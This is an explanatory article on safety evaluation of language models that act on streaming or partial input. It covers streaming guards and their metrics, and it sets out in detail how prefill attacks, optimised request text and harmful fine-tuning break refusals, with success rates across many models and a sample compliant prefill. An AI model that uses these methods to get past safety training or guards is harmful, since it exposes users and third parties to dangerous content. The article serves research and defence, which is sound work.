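# Safety evaluation of models acting on incomplete or streaming inputs

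## What does it mean for a model to act on incomplete input?

A language model acts on incomplete input when it produces text, speech or an action before the text it depends on has ended. This is common. Code editors suggest the rest of a line while a programmer types, voice assistants start a search while the speaker is still talking, and chat products display an answer as the model writes it. The usual safety test gives the model a whole request, and a judge reads the request and the finished answer. Results from such a test may not hold for a model that has only a prefix, which is the part of a text from its beginning up to some point. They also may not hold when a guard, a separate classifier that judges whether a request or an answer is safe, has only a prefix.

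### Tokens, prefixes and streaming

Models read and write text in tokens. A token can be a character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* puts the average English token at roughly four characters, or three-quarters of a word, so a 450-word answer is about 600 tokens.

An ordinary language model writes those 600 tokens one at a time. It reads the prompt and whatever text the answer already has, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software around it picks one and adds it to the end. Then the cycle starts again with a text one token longer. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a guide for developers, likens this to a program loop that runs once per token. If $x$ is the prompt and $t_1, \dots, t_n$ are the tokens of the answer, then

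$$\Pr(t_1,\dots,t_n \mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\Pr(t_i \mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}).$$

Every factor on the right depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens. The formula has no term for who wrote those earlier tokens, which is why a person can start an answer and have the model continue it. The model also can't change earlier tokens, so it can add "sorry, that was wrong", but the wrong sentence stays in the text.

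O'Donoghue and Flennerhag introduced one exception, *DiffusionGemma* (2026), an experimental Google model that writes whole blocks of text at once. According to Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained*, it starts from 256 random tokens and refines them all together, so it can revise any position within the block. For longer texts, it finishes one block, appends it and starts the next, so there is still a prefix, which grows 256 tokens at a time.

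Streaming means sending text, speech or video piece by piece while the rest is still in production. It is optional: by default, according to OpenAI's *Streaming API responses*, the company's servers generate the entire output before they send anything. What streaming buys is easiest to see from Microsoft's formula for response time:

total time = time to first token + (average time between tokens × number of tokens)

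Streaming doesn't change the total time a model takes to answer, but it lets the reader start when the first token arrives. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis gives figures on its page *GPT-6 Astra* for a September 2026 OpenAI model that GPT-6.2 Astra has since replaced. At its lowest effort setting, the model took 3.07 seconds to reach the first token of its answer. Its top output speed was about 54 tokens a second, so a 600-token answer would take another 11 seconds to write. The reader would therefore wait about 3 seconds with streaming and 14 without it.

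OpenAI's *Latency optimization* is out of date on streaming for models that reason before they answer. It calls streaming the most effective way to make users wait less and says that it cuts the wait to a second or less. At maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra needed 200 seconds to reach its first answer token because it first works through reasoning that the user never sees, so streaming the answer saves 11 seconds out of 211. The case for showing unchecked text early is therefore much weaker for such models than in a quick chat.

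### Whose text is unfinished?

Sometimes the user's request is incomplete. An autocomplete system gets half a query or half a program. A user who tells a voice assistant to "transfer the money to Anna" may be about to add "once the invoice arrives". If the assistant starts the transfer after "Anna", it has made a speculative tool call, which is an action or lookup started from a partial request before anyone knows whether the request is complete. Developers routinely use a less risky form of this approach. OpenAI suggests generating the reply while the safety check on the request is still running, then cancelling the reply if the check fails. Nothing has left the system at that point, so a wrong guess wastes only some computation.

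In other cases the request is complete, but the model starts from an incomplete answer. Someone else, such as a developer or an attacker, writes the first words of the answer, and the model continues from there. This inserted text is called a prefill, and it can lead a model to comply with a request it would otherwise refuse.

A guard can also act on incomplete text. A streaming guard judges every prefix of an answer as the model writes it. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React* that the same guard often reads the user's message in full but the streamed answer only in part. This is true when the user has typed and sent the message, but with live speech the guard may have only part of the request too.

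These situations call for different remedies. A model that has received only part of a user's request can wait for the rest or ask for it. If the model is partway through its own answer, it can still switch to a refusal. A guard doesn't write any of the answer, but it can stop the text, hold it back or let it through, and it has to choose before the model has written the rest.

### One opening, three answers

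*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), the report on an openly released streaming guard, gives an example of how little a prefix can reveal about the rest of an answer: "To synthesise this compound, you would first need". Three very different answers could begin with these exact words. One might mention a licence and a supervised laboratory, then refuse to say more. Another might give a textbook overview that names the general type of reaction and explains why chemists use it. A third might list reagents, quantities and temperatures for making something dangerous.

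The prompt helps with interpretation, because the same words can mean different things after a question about aspirin and after a question about a nerve agent. But it doesn't determine whether the answer is harmful, since a model may refuse the nerve-agent question or give a harmful answer to an innocent one. Lenin and colleagues describe a benign question about pesticide toxicity whose answer turns into a synthesis route several paragraphs in. An opening refusal is also weak evidence that an answer is safe, because the model may then explain how people generally do what it declined to help with.

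The correct label for the prefix depends on what the label is meant to measure. If it measures whether anything unsafe has appeared yet, the prefix about the compound is safe. If it measures whether something unsafe is likely to follow, the label depends on how often the continuations turn harmful, and so on the prompt and the model. Kavumba and colleagues make the same point with "To build a bomb, first you must". A guard that looks for text that is already unsafe may correctly pass this prefix, while a guard that forecasts the rest should give it a high risk score if the likely continuations are harmful.

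Giving every prefix of an answer the same safety label as the finished answer mislabels the earliest prefixes. For example, "I" or "The" is labeled unsafe whenever it begins an unsafe answer.

### Why not wait for the end?

Full detection, which means judging an answer only once it is complete, avoids the ambiguity, but *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a drawback to each way of using it. If the provider shows the text at once and withdraws it after a bad verdict, the user has already read it. If the provider holds the text back until the verdict arrives, every user waits, including the great majority who asked for nothing harmful. For the 600-token answer above, the wait is at least the 11 seconds the model takes to write it.

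Some products use guards built for complete outputs on streaming text by running them on each growing prefix, according to Li and colleagues. This is an example of partial detection, or judging an answer from the part written so far. It works, but it is wasteful and catches problems rather late, since these guards learned from complete texts and judge best when most of the answer is there. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, therefore overstates a little when it calls guards that need a complete output "fundamentally incompatible" with streaming. OpenAI warns customers that partial answers may be harder to evaluate. The moderation scores it supplies with an answer arrive only after the full output is available, so a developer who streams the text and relies on those scores will learn of a problem after the reader has seen it.

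OpenAI advises developers who need to moderate streamed text to send it to their own server first, process it in chunks and pass each chunk on. This is a compromise, since the reader waits for one chunk at a time and the guard has somewhat more than one new token to base each decision on.

A premature action can be harder to undo than premature text. A product can hide a sentence it has displayed, possibly before the user has read it, but it may be unable to reverse a payment or recall an email to a third party. If a model makes a payment before the user finishes the request with "once the invoice arrives", the condition comes too late to prevent it. A mistaken lookup usually does less harm, though a search sent to an outside service has already disclosed whatever the query contained.

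### How a guard can succeed or fail

The point at which an answer first becomes unsafe is its onset. If an answer is unsafe, a streaming guard can make a right stop, before the user has seen unsafe text or within some small allowance. It can make a late stop, after a stretch of exposure, the unsafe text a user sees between the onset and the stop. Or it can miss the answer altogether. If an answer is safe, the error to fear is a false alarm, where the guard interrupts something harmless. (When a safe answer simply runs to its end, the guard has done its job and nobody notices.)

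Kavumba and colleagues tested their guard, StreamGuard, on 813 unsafe answers. Its largest version stopped 92.6% on time (about 753 answers) and 2.5% late (about 20), and missed 4.9% (about 40). A stop counts as on time even if the guard waits until the end of the sentence that human or automated labelling marked as unsafe, so most of that sentence can still get through. The false alarm rate was 4.5% on a separate set of harmless answers that share vocabulary with dangerous requests.

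Most published scores use older measures that ignore timing and record only whether the guard flagged an answer. Lenin and colleagues report enough about one test, XSTest-Response, to calculate these measures by hand. The test has 446 answers, about 78 unsafe and 368 safe. HaloGuard 2.0 flagged 73 of the unsafe answers and missed 5, and it also flagged about 20 safe ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
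|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are unsafe | 73 / (73 + 20) | 78.5% |
| Recall | Share of unsafe answers that the guard flags | 73 / 78 | 93.6% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2 × 0.785 × 0.936 / (0.785 + 0.936) | 85.4% |
| False positive rate | Share of safe answers that the guard flags | 20 / 368 | 5.4% |

Accuracy would be a poor substitute, because a guard that never flagged anything would be right on 368 of these 446 answers (82.5%) while missing every harmful one.

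Precision depends heavily on how common unsafe answers are. Suppose only 100 of a product's 10,000 answers are unsafe, and the guard keeps the same recall and false positive rate. It catches about 94 of the 100 and wrongly flags about 538 of the other 9,900, so precision drops from 78.5% to about 15%. F1 also depends on the mix of answers. StreamGuard's F1 of 97.5% comes from a test that holds only unsafe answers, so false alarms are impossible and precision is always 100%. The F1 therefore depends only on the guard's recall, which is 95.1%. That recall counts both on-time and late stops, so it doesn't show how much a user read before the guard stopped the answer.

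The last common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which requires the guard's scores as well as its verdicts. A guard usually gives each answer a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false positive rate. Plotting one against the other at different thresholds gives a curve, and AUC is the area under it. AUC equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe answer scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting half. For example, if two unsafe answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three safe ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the unsafe answer scores higher in five of the six pairs. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

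AUC is convenient because it doesn't require a threshold, but a product needs one, and the choice matters. Lenin and colleagues found that a separate threshold for each test would have raised their average F1 by about three points. They sensibly used a single rule for all the tests because a deployed guard can't identify which test a request resembles.

### Evaluation granularity

All of these measures depend on evaluation granularity, the unit on which safety is judged: a token, a sentence, a chunk, a finished answer or a whole conversation. A guard that wrongly flags one safe prefix in 10,000 has an error rate of 0.01% when counted by token. But a flag at any prefix stops the answer, and a 600-token answer has 600 prefixes. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be $1 - 0.9999^{600}$, or about 5.8%. Real errors cluster because neighbouring prefixes are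 nearly the same text, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above 0.01%.

Labeling text in coarser units hides detail, because a label can be correct for a whole answer but wrong for many of its sentences. Li and colleagues had a language model label each sentence in 12,677 harmful answers to harmful prompts, and it labeled only 46% of the sentences as harmful.

The measured rate of unsafe behaviour also depends on whether answers or conversations are counted. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested eight models on 500 scripted medical scenarios. In each, a user describes a serious condition, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication guidance, then sends two follow-up messages with the same aim. An automated judge labelled all the answers, and it agreed with physicians on 94.3% of a sample. For the same models and transcripts, 26.4% of the 4,000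 first answers were unsafe, as were 47.5% of all 12,000 answers, and 71.6% of conversations contained at least one unsafe answer.

The choice of unit can also affect which model looks safer. Jamil and Schmitt ranked the models by how often the first answer was unsafe, and again by how often a safe first answer was later followed by unsafe guidance. Four of the 28 pairs of models changed order between the two rankings.

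An evaluation that chooses a unit to score must also decide whether later events can change the verdict on an earlier answer. In 495 of the medical conversations the second answer was unsafe and the third was safe again, and Jamil and Schmitt still count those conversations as failures because the user had already received the unsafe guidance. *DailySafe* (2026), a test built on everyday conversations with images, has a similar rule. Later evidence does not make an earlier answer unsafe, and a later correction does not erase unsafe guidance already given. The rule also applies within a single streamed answer. If the second paragraph gives a dangerous dose and the fifth withdraws it, a judge who reads the finished text may well pass it, but a person reading along sees the dose three paragraphs before the correction.

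## Why do models that refuse a request comply once their answer has been started for them?

The best-supported explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins. When a prefill supplies an opening that isn't a refusal, the model continues it much as it would have without that training.

### The prefill test

The test needs a harmful request and a harmful answer to it. The tester puts the first $k$ tokens of that answer at the start of the model's reply, lets the model continue, and asks a judge whether the result is harmful. If $x$ is the request and $h_1,\dots,h_k$ are the supplied tokens, the model draws its first token of its own from

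$$\Pr(y_{k+1}\mid x,\,h_1,\dots,h_k).$$

Repeating this for $N$ requests gives the harmful-answer rate at $k$:

$$R(k)=\frac{\text{number of harmful continuations after } k \text{ supplied tokens}}{N}.$$

Plotting $R(k)$ against $k$ gives the prefill curve. Its first point, $R(0)$, is the ordinary refusal test, and a low value there doesn't tell us much about the rest of the curve. To see why, split the probability of a complete harmful answer $h$ into the chance that the model starts it and the chance that it finishes it:

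$$\Pr(h\mid x)=\Pr(h_{\le k}\mid x)\times\Pr(h_{>k}\mid x,\,h_{\le k}).$$

Suppose a model starts a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts but, having started, finishes it half the time. An ordinary test would find one complete harmful answer in 20,000 attempts. A prefill test supplies the start, so it measures only how often the model finishes, which is one time in two. Safety training can make the rate in ordinary tests arbitrarily low by reducing only the chance that the model starts a harmful answer.

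The results depend on what the judge sees and how long the prefill is. If the judge reads the supplied text along with the continuation, it may blame the model for words the tester wrote. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) therefore hid the prefill from their judges in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*. A long prefill already contains part of the harmful answer, so the far end of the curve measures help given to someone who already has some of the information.

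### What safety training changes

The standard account of this weakness comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They studied two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, each in a base version trained only to predict text and an aligned version trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. They tested the models on HEx-PHI, a benchmark of 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

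The aligned Llama model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the instructions, and the aligned Gemma model began with "I am unable" on 96.7%. Qi and colleagues then supplied openings like these to the base models, which had no refusal training. Without a supplied opening, base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% after "I cannot" and to 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". For base Gemma, the longer phrase lowered the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. This makes sense, since people who write "I apologize, but I cannot" rarely go on to do what they were asked. But it also means that a model could get a nearly perfect score on the ordinary test even if training only made a few opening words very likely.

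To find out whether training had in fact taken this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the aligned and base models one token at a time. They used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with its safeguards removed to write a harmful answer to each of the 330 instructions. At position $k$, both models read the same instruction and the same first $k-1$ tokens of the harmful answer, and each assigned probabilities to every possible next token $v$. The gap between the two sets of probabilities is their Kullback–Leibler divergence:

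$$D_k=\sum_v \Pr_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})\,\log\frac{\Pr_{\text{aligned}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}{\Pr_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,h_{<k})}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly. If the aligned model gives a refusal word 90% probability and one alternative 10%, and the base model does the reverse, the divergence is $0.9\ln 9+0.1\ln\tfrac{1}{9}$, or about 1.76. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later. Further into a harmful answer, the aligned model's predictions were close to those of a model with no safety training.

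The prefill results fit this explanation. With no prefill, the aligned Llama model's harmful-answer rate was close to zero. It was 42.1% after 5 tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% after 10, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. About three-quarters of the rise therefore came from the first 5 tokens, or roughly four English words, and the last 20 added less than one percentage point. The rate levels off not far below the 68.6% that the base model reached with no prefill.

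Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer because of how developers train these models. In supervised training, the model imitates answers that people have written, and nobody naturally writes half of a harmful answer and then a refusal. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a score for its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening, so it stops learning what should follow one. This argument is good but untested, because Meta's training pipeline for Llama 2 isn't public and they couldn't retrain the model from scratch in a different way.

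The same explanation applies to attacks that don't start the model's answer for it. Some attackers use an optimisation program to find text that, when added to the request, makes the model more likely to begin by agreeing. Others sample many answers at unusual settings until one doesn't begin with a refusal. A few steps of further training on harmful examples can also stop a model from refusing, and the early tokens of its answers change most. In one run with 100 such examples, Llama's harmful-answer rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six updates.

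### Training on answers that change course

If the trouble is that models never see a refusal in the middle of a harmful answer, the obvious repair is to show them some. Qi and colleagues collected 256 harmful instructions, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. Half the time, they trained aligned Llama to refuse at once. The other half, they inserted the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, with $k$ chosen evenly between 1 and 100, and trained the model to produce the refusal from there. The quantity to minimise was

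$$-\log \Pr(r\mid x,\,h_{\le k}).$$

The resulting text reads strangely because a sentence of instructions breaks off and an apology begins. To keep the model useful, the training data also included harmless instructions paired with the original model's answers, weighted four times as heavily as the safety examples.

| Test | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
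| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised text added to the request (HEx-PHI) | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised text added to the request (AdvBench) | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Unusual sampling settings (HEx-PHI) | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Unusual sampling settings (MaliciousInstruct) | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful. On a general test of instruction following, a judge preferred its answers to those of an older OpenAI model 49.5% of the time, down from 51.8%.

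These are large improvements for 256 examples, but the prefill rows are the easiest case for the method because every length tested was within the range the model had trained on. All the results also come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Optimised text still worked on 18.4% of the HEx-PHI instructions, so either the repair leaves some openings uncovered or these attacks do more than change the opening. Further training on harmful data could still break the repaired model. Qi and colleagues expect that attackers who adapt to the method may get past it, and later defences face the same problem.

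Their other proposal protects the opening when a customer fine-tunes a model on new data. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token in the training answers pulls on the model with its full force. Qi and colleagues multiply the pull at position $t$ by

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+e^{-\beta_t\Delta_t}},\qquad \Delta_t=\log\frac{\Pr_{\text{original}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\Pr_{\text{new}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}.$$

At the start of training, the original and new models give each token the same probability, so $w_t=1$ and training proceeds as usual. As the new model makes a training token more likely than the original did, the weight falls, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it fall faster. $\beta_t$ is set to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for everything after. If a training token has become ten times as likely as it was, its weight is about 2% of the starting value at the third position but still about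 89% at the fiftieth.

With this constraint, Llama's harmful-answer rate after fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without it. The model still learned most of what legitimate customers would want to teach it, scoring 98.5% rather than 99.1% on a database-query task and 37.4% rather than 41.7% on school mathematics. The result is strong evidence that the first five tokens matter, because the constraint barely restricted changes to the later ones. But it doesn't show that the model resists prefill, because the harmful-answer rates come from tests in which the model wrote its own opening.

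### How widespread the weakness was in 2026

Struppek and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI tested whether the problem extends beyond Llama 2, which is an old model. They tested 50 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download and run) from six providers, all dating from 2025 or earlier. Their main test set has 179 plainly harmful requests, with a focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They wrote prefills in 23 styles, with 5 variants of each, giving 115 attempts per request. They counted an attempt as successful only if two automated judges both rated the response as seriously harmful.

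In their results for six large recent models, the single best style succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. It succeeded on only about 32% for the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which reasons before it answers. At least one of the 115 attempts succeeded on close to 100% of requests for nearly every model and on 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. GPT-OSS-120B's figures come from the prefill placement that worked best. In another placement, at least one attempt succeeded on only 25% of requests.

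When each request is tried 115 times, even a small chance of success per attempt produces a high overall rate. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one would succeed on $1-0.96^{115}$, or 99%, of requests. To control for this, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times without prefill. DeepSeek-R1 still gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests, so prefill doesn't explain most of its near-100% failure rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused far more consistently without prefill, so the jump in their failure rates with it is much better evidence of prefill's effect.

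Larger models were no safer. Within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS families, the rates were similar at every size, and in one other family the larger models did worse. One would expect this if the weakness depends on the kind of training rather than on general ability.

The rates also depend on whether the judges count a model's visible reasoning or only its final answer. Several of the reasoning models wrote detailed harmful instructions in their visible reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues rightly count these cases as failures, because a person who runs an open-weight model can read its reasoning. A test of the final answer alone would have passed them. Brůna, Bridges and Ek found in *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (2026) that reasoning written in advance by someone other than the model can make a prefill more effective on some models.

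It is less clear how much prefilling adds to what a determined person could already do. Someone with a model's weights can also edit them to remove refusals. Struppek and colleagues tested versions of three of the models edited this way and got harmful answers to between 78% and 98% of requests, roughly what all the prefills together achieved. Prefilling takes less skill, since it needs only a few lines of code and works on the model as released. But fixing prefilling alone would not secure an open-weight model. The severity of the harm is also uncertain, because the requests were mostly general ones that need little specialist reasoning, and nobody checked whether the instructions would work.

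Tests of three models served through their companies' own interfaces show that a model can write text from left to right and still resist a prefill. Brůna and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to each model and, without a prefill, got at most one harmful answer from any of them. With a short prefill, the rate of harmful answers was 78% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview and 19% to 56% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, depending on the wording, but only 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic lists susceptibility to prefill among its evaluations of that model, so the resistance is probably deliberate, although the test can't show which part of the training produced it. The test also used only one or two prefills per prompt, which is far less demanding than trying 115.

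### What happens inside the model

These results concern what models write. They leave open whether a prefill hides the harmfulness of the request from the model, or whether the model registers it and complies anyway. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examines this question in four small open-weight models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and includes some of the same tests on larger models.

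Kwon's main tool was a probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Kwon trained the probe to separate harmful from harmless requests using the activations at the last token of the prompt. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probe separated them almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.996. Starting the answer with a short, agreeable prefill cut that model's refusals from 100 out of 100 harmful requests to 3. Yet the probe scored harmful requests about as high when the model complied as when it refused, with averages of 0.975 and 0.966, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests.

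Part of this result is true by construction, as Kwon points out, because the model reads from left to right and a prefill that comes after the prompt can't change anything computed at the prompt. The informative finding is that compliance wasn't limited to requests with a weak signal. With a milder prefill, which the model resisted on 41 of 70 requests, the strength of the signal modestly predicted the outcome (an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72). So the signal does influence refusal, but a strong prefill outweighs it.

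To find where in the answer this happens, Kwon added the harm signal back into the model's activations at different points in a window covering the prefill and the next 18 tokens. Adding it over the first half of the window restored refusals on 42% of requests, about the same as adding it over the whole window (41%). Adding it over the second half restored refusals on 6%, even at double strength, and adding it only at the opening position restored them on 9%. Some of the effect comes from disturbing the activations at all, because a random signal of the same size restored refusals on about 14% of requests in a companion test. Still, the early part of the answer matters most, and adding the signal at a single token isn't enough.

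Models use attention to draw on earlier tokens when they compute the next one. Kwon blocked the early tokens of the answer from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose from 3% to 24%, and the share of answers with harmful procedures fell from 51% to 18%. When Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt instead, refusals were at 1%. This may mean that the prefill had been suppressing a safety mechanism, which became active again when attention to the prefill was blocked.

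But Kwon then repeated the experiment on the base version of the same model, which has no refusal training for the prefill to suppress. Harmful content fell there too, from 64% to 25%, while the comparison block left it at 64%. A base model with 7 billion parameters gave a similar result. The simplest reading is that a prefill works through ordinary continuation, with the opening words shaping what follows in any language model, safety-trained or not. Safety training adds refusal as a fallback. When the block weakened the prefill's influence, the aligned model shifted towards refusal words about eight times as strongly as the base model did.

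These findings come from one independent researcher, and the full set of interventions covers only two small models. A prefill also cut refusals in larger models, from 98% to 24% in one with 7 billion parameters and from 100% to 15% in one with 14 billion. It is unknown whether the explanation of what happens inside the models holds for the largest current ones. Kwon detected refusals by searching for set phrases, which could mistake a vague or broken answer for compliance, but on closer reading, 45 of 48 non-refusals from the smallest model contained harmful content.

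### Do the two explanations conflict?

The findings of Qi and colleagues and of Kwon don't conflict, because they describe different things. Qi and colleagues compared the output probabilities of two models and found that safety training had left the later part of a harmful answer almost unchanged. Kwon looked at activations within a model and found that they still encoded the harmfulness of the request. Safety training can mainly affect the start of an answer even if the model represents harm well.

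The experiment on the base model fits especially well with the earlier study. If an aligned model resembles its base version once a harmful answer is under way, weakening the prefill's influence should affect both similarly, and it did. Five tokens were enough to break Llama's refusals, while Kwon had to change the activations at more than one position to restore them. These results needn't conflict, because breaking a refusal may take a different number of tokens than restoring it.

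Kwon's results count against a cruder version of the shallow account, in which a model has only learned to apologise when a request contains alarming words. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused every harmful request that lacked such words. Alarming words still had some influence, since the model refused 59% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 8% of plainly harmless ones.

Nobody has yet connected the two accounts directly. Kwon suggests repeating the attention experiment on two matched models, one with shallow safety training and one with deep. If the repair by Qi and colleagues works as intended, the deeply trained model should use the harm signal at points where the shallowly trained one just continues the text.

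The explanations also suggest different defences. Qi and colleagues would change the model so that it can recover from a prefill. Kwon's findings support using a guard that reads only the user's request, as many products already do, because a prefill arrives too late to affect the guard. In its main test, Kwon's probe flagged every harmful request and no ordinary harmless ones. However, it also flagged 12% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, and it was much less sensitive to harmful requests phrased differently from its training examples. A guard on the request offers less protection when the attacker disguises the request, and none when the attacker runs the model and can switch the guard off.

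### Who can start an answer?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls all of its input, including the start of its answer. When the model runs on a company's servers, the caller can supply that start, called a prefill, only if the interface allows it. In the usual form, as Anthropic describes it, the caller ends the conversation with a message in the assistant's role, and the model continues from where that message ends.

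Companies introduced the feature for ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older guide for developers, recommended it for skipping preambles, enforcing a data format and keeping a character consistent in role-play. The full title of Mistral AI's *Prefix Use Cases* also includes "Anti-Jailbreaking". An agreeable opening steers a model away from safety, but a cautious one can steer it towards safety, as the refusal phrases did for the base models.

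Anthropic has since removed prefill from its newer models. According to the *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error if a request ends with a partial answer, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept one. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists the same restriction for those two models. The Sonnet guide tells developers to replace several uses of prefill, including getting past unwanted refusals, so honest customers had been relying on the same effect that attackers exploit.

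Brůna and colleagues report that OpenAI's two main text interfaces ignore a prefill (a supplied opening for the answer) and write a fresh answer. They also found that Google's own interface for Gemini 3 had stopped accepting prefills, although a second Google interface, built for compatibility with OpenAI's software, still accepted them. According to a vendor's guide from EvoLink (2026), Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and every later Gemini model reject a request that ends with a turn in the model's role.

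Other companies still offer the feature. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documents a beta setting that forces the answer to begin with the caller's text, and Mistral AI's documentation describes a similar one. Groq offers the feature for every text model it hosts, according to its *Assistant Message Prefilling* page, and Huawei Cloud supports it on its model-hosting service, according to documentation updated in August 2026. The feature is therefore easiest to find at companies that serve open-weight models, and Struppek and colleagues found the weakness in almost all the open-weight models they tested.

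Rejecting prefills blocks the most direct way to exploit the weakness but does not change how the model behaves after a harmful opening. An attacker can still try to make the model write such an opening itself, for example with the optimised strings. The restriction also hinders safety research, because outside testers can no longer measure $R(k)$ beyond $k=0$ through the same interface and must rely on the developer to run the test and publish the curve.

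## Can training make a model refuse partway through an answer?

Training can make some models refuse partway through a harmful answer when someone else has supplied only a short opening. The evidence is much weaker for long openings. In one set of tests, models trained to refuse within the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer did so only about 40% of the time after 500 tokens.

The aim is to train a model to stop or change course even when its answer has begun badly. Kwon showed that this is possible in a small model by restoring the internal state it has when it refuses, which brought refusals back to 74% despite an agreeable prefill. Training has to achieve something similar without anyone changing the activations directly.

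A model that has begun an unsafe answer can continue from the bad opening into a refusal, as in the repair by Qi and colleagues, or discard the opening. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes models that learn to write a special reset token after an unsafe passage and then start the answer again. The software deletes everything up to that token before returning the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a version in which the model marks the type of violation and how far back to go, so it needn't rewrite everything. Both methods suit answers that the user sees only when they are complete, rather than streamed ones.

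### An early attempt with examples in the prompt

Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, tried to make models refuse partway through an answer without training them. They put examples in the prompt, each with a harmful question and an answer that starts to agree, then says "however" and refuses. They tested nine open models with a six-token prefill.

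On one set of requests, the attack success rate fell from 91.3% to 4.0% for Vicuna-13B and from 86.7% to 0.2% for Falcon-7B, but only from 95.4% to 63.1% for Mistral-7B. Training on examples of plain refusals left Vicuna-13B at 86.0%, as expected, because those examples show a model how to begin an answer with a refusal, and with a prefill the beginning is already written.

The defence worked less well on another set of requests, where Vicuna-13B's rate fell only from 64.4% to 49.1%. On a third set, the examples cut Vicuna-7B's rate to 10%, but it rose to between 72% and 78% when the attacker combined the prefill with other known tricks, such as an instruction not to refuse. Most of the models also began to refuse many harmless requests, and anyone who runs the model can delete the examples.

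### Training several independent ways to refuse

Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, start from a weakness in how models represent refusal. Take a model's average activations $h$ on harmful requests and subtract its average activations on harmless ones:

$$v=\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[h(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[h(x)].$$

In the first experiment, removing the activations' component along this single direction made all four models far more likely to comply. The paper calls such models fail-open because they answer when one mechanism fails. A fail-closed model would still refuse through other mechanisms.

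Their training runs in rounds. Each round finds a direction that the model currently needs in order to refuse, deletes it along with all the directions from earlier rounds, and trains the model to refuse without them. If the columns of $Q_k$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the first $k$ directions, the deletion is

$$h'=h-Q_kQ_k^{\top}h,$$

and the model learns to make a refusal $r$ likely while it works with $h'$ instead of $h$. A second term keeps its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, deleting all ten directions raised the harmful-answer rate from 0% to only 1%.

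The main tests used six attacks that alter the request. Across five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, the average attack success rate fell from about 28% to 1.6%. For the prefill test, Coalson and Hong started the model's answer with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of a sentence agreeing to help, such as "Sure, here is how to create malware". The average success rate over all models and prefill lengths fell from 49.6% to 21.7%.

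That average describes none of the models well. The rate was at most 5.5% for Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but 83.5% to 87.5% for Llama 3 8B. Without Llama 3 8B, the average would be about 6%.

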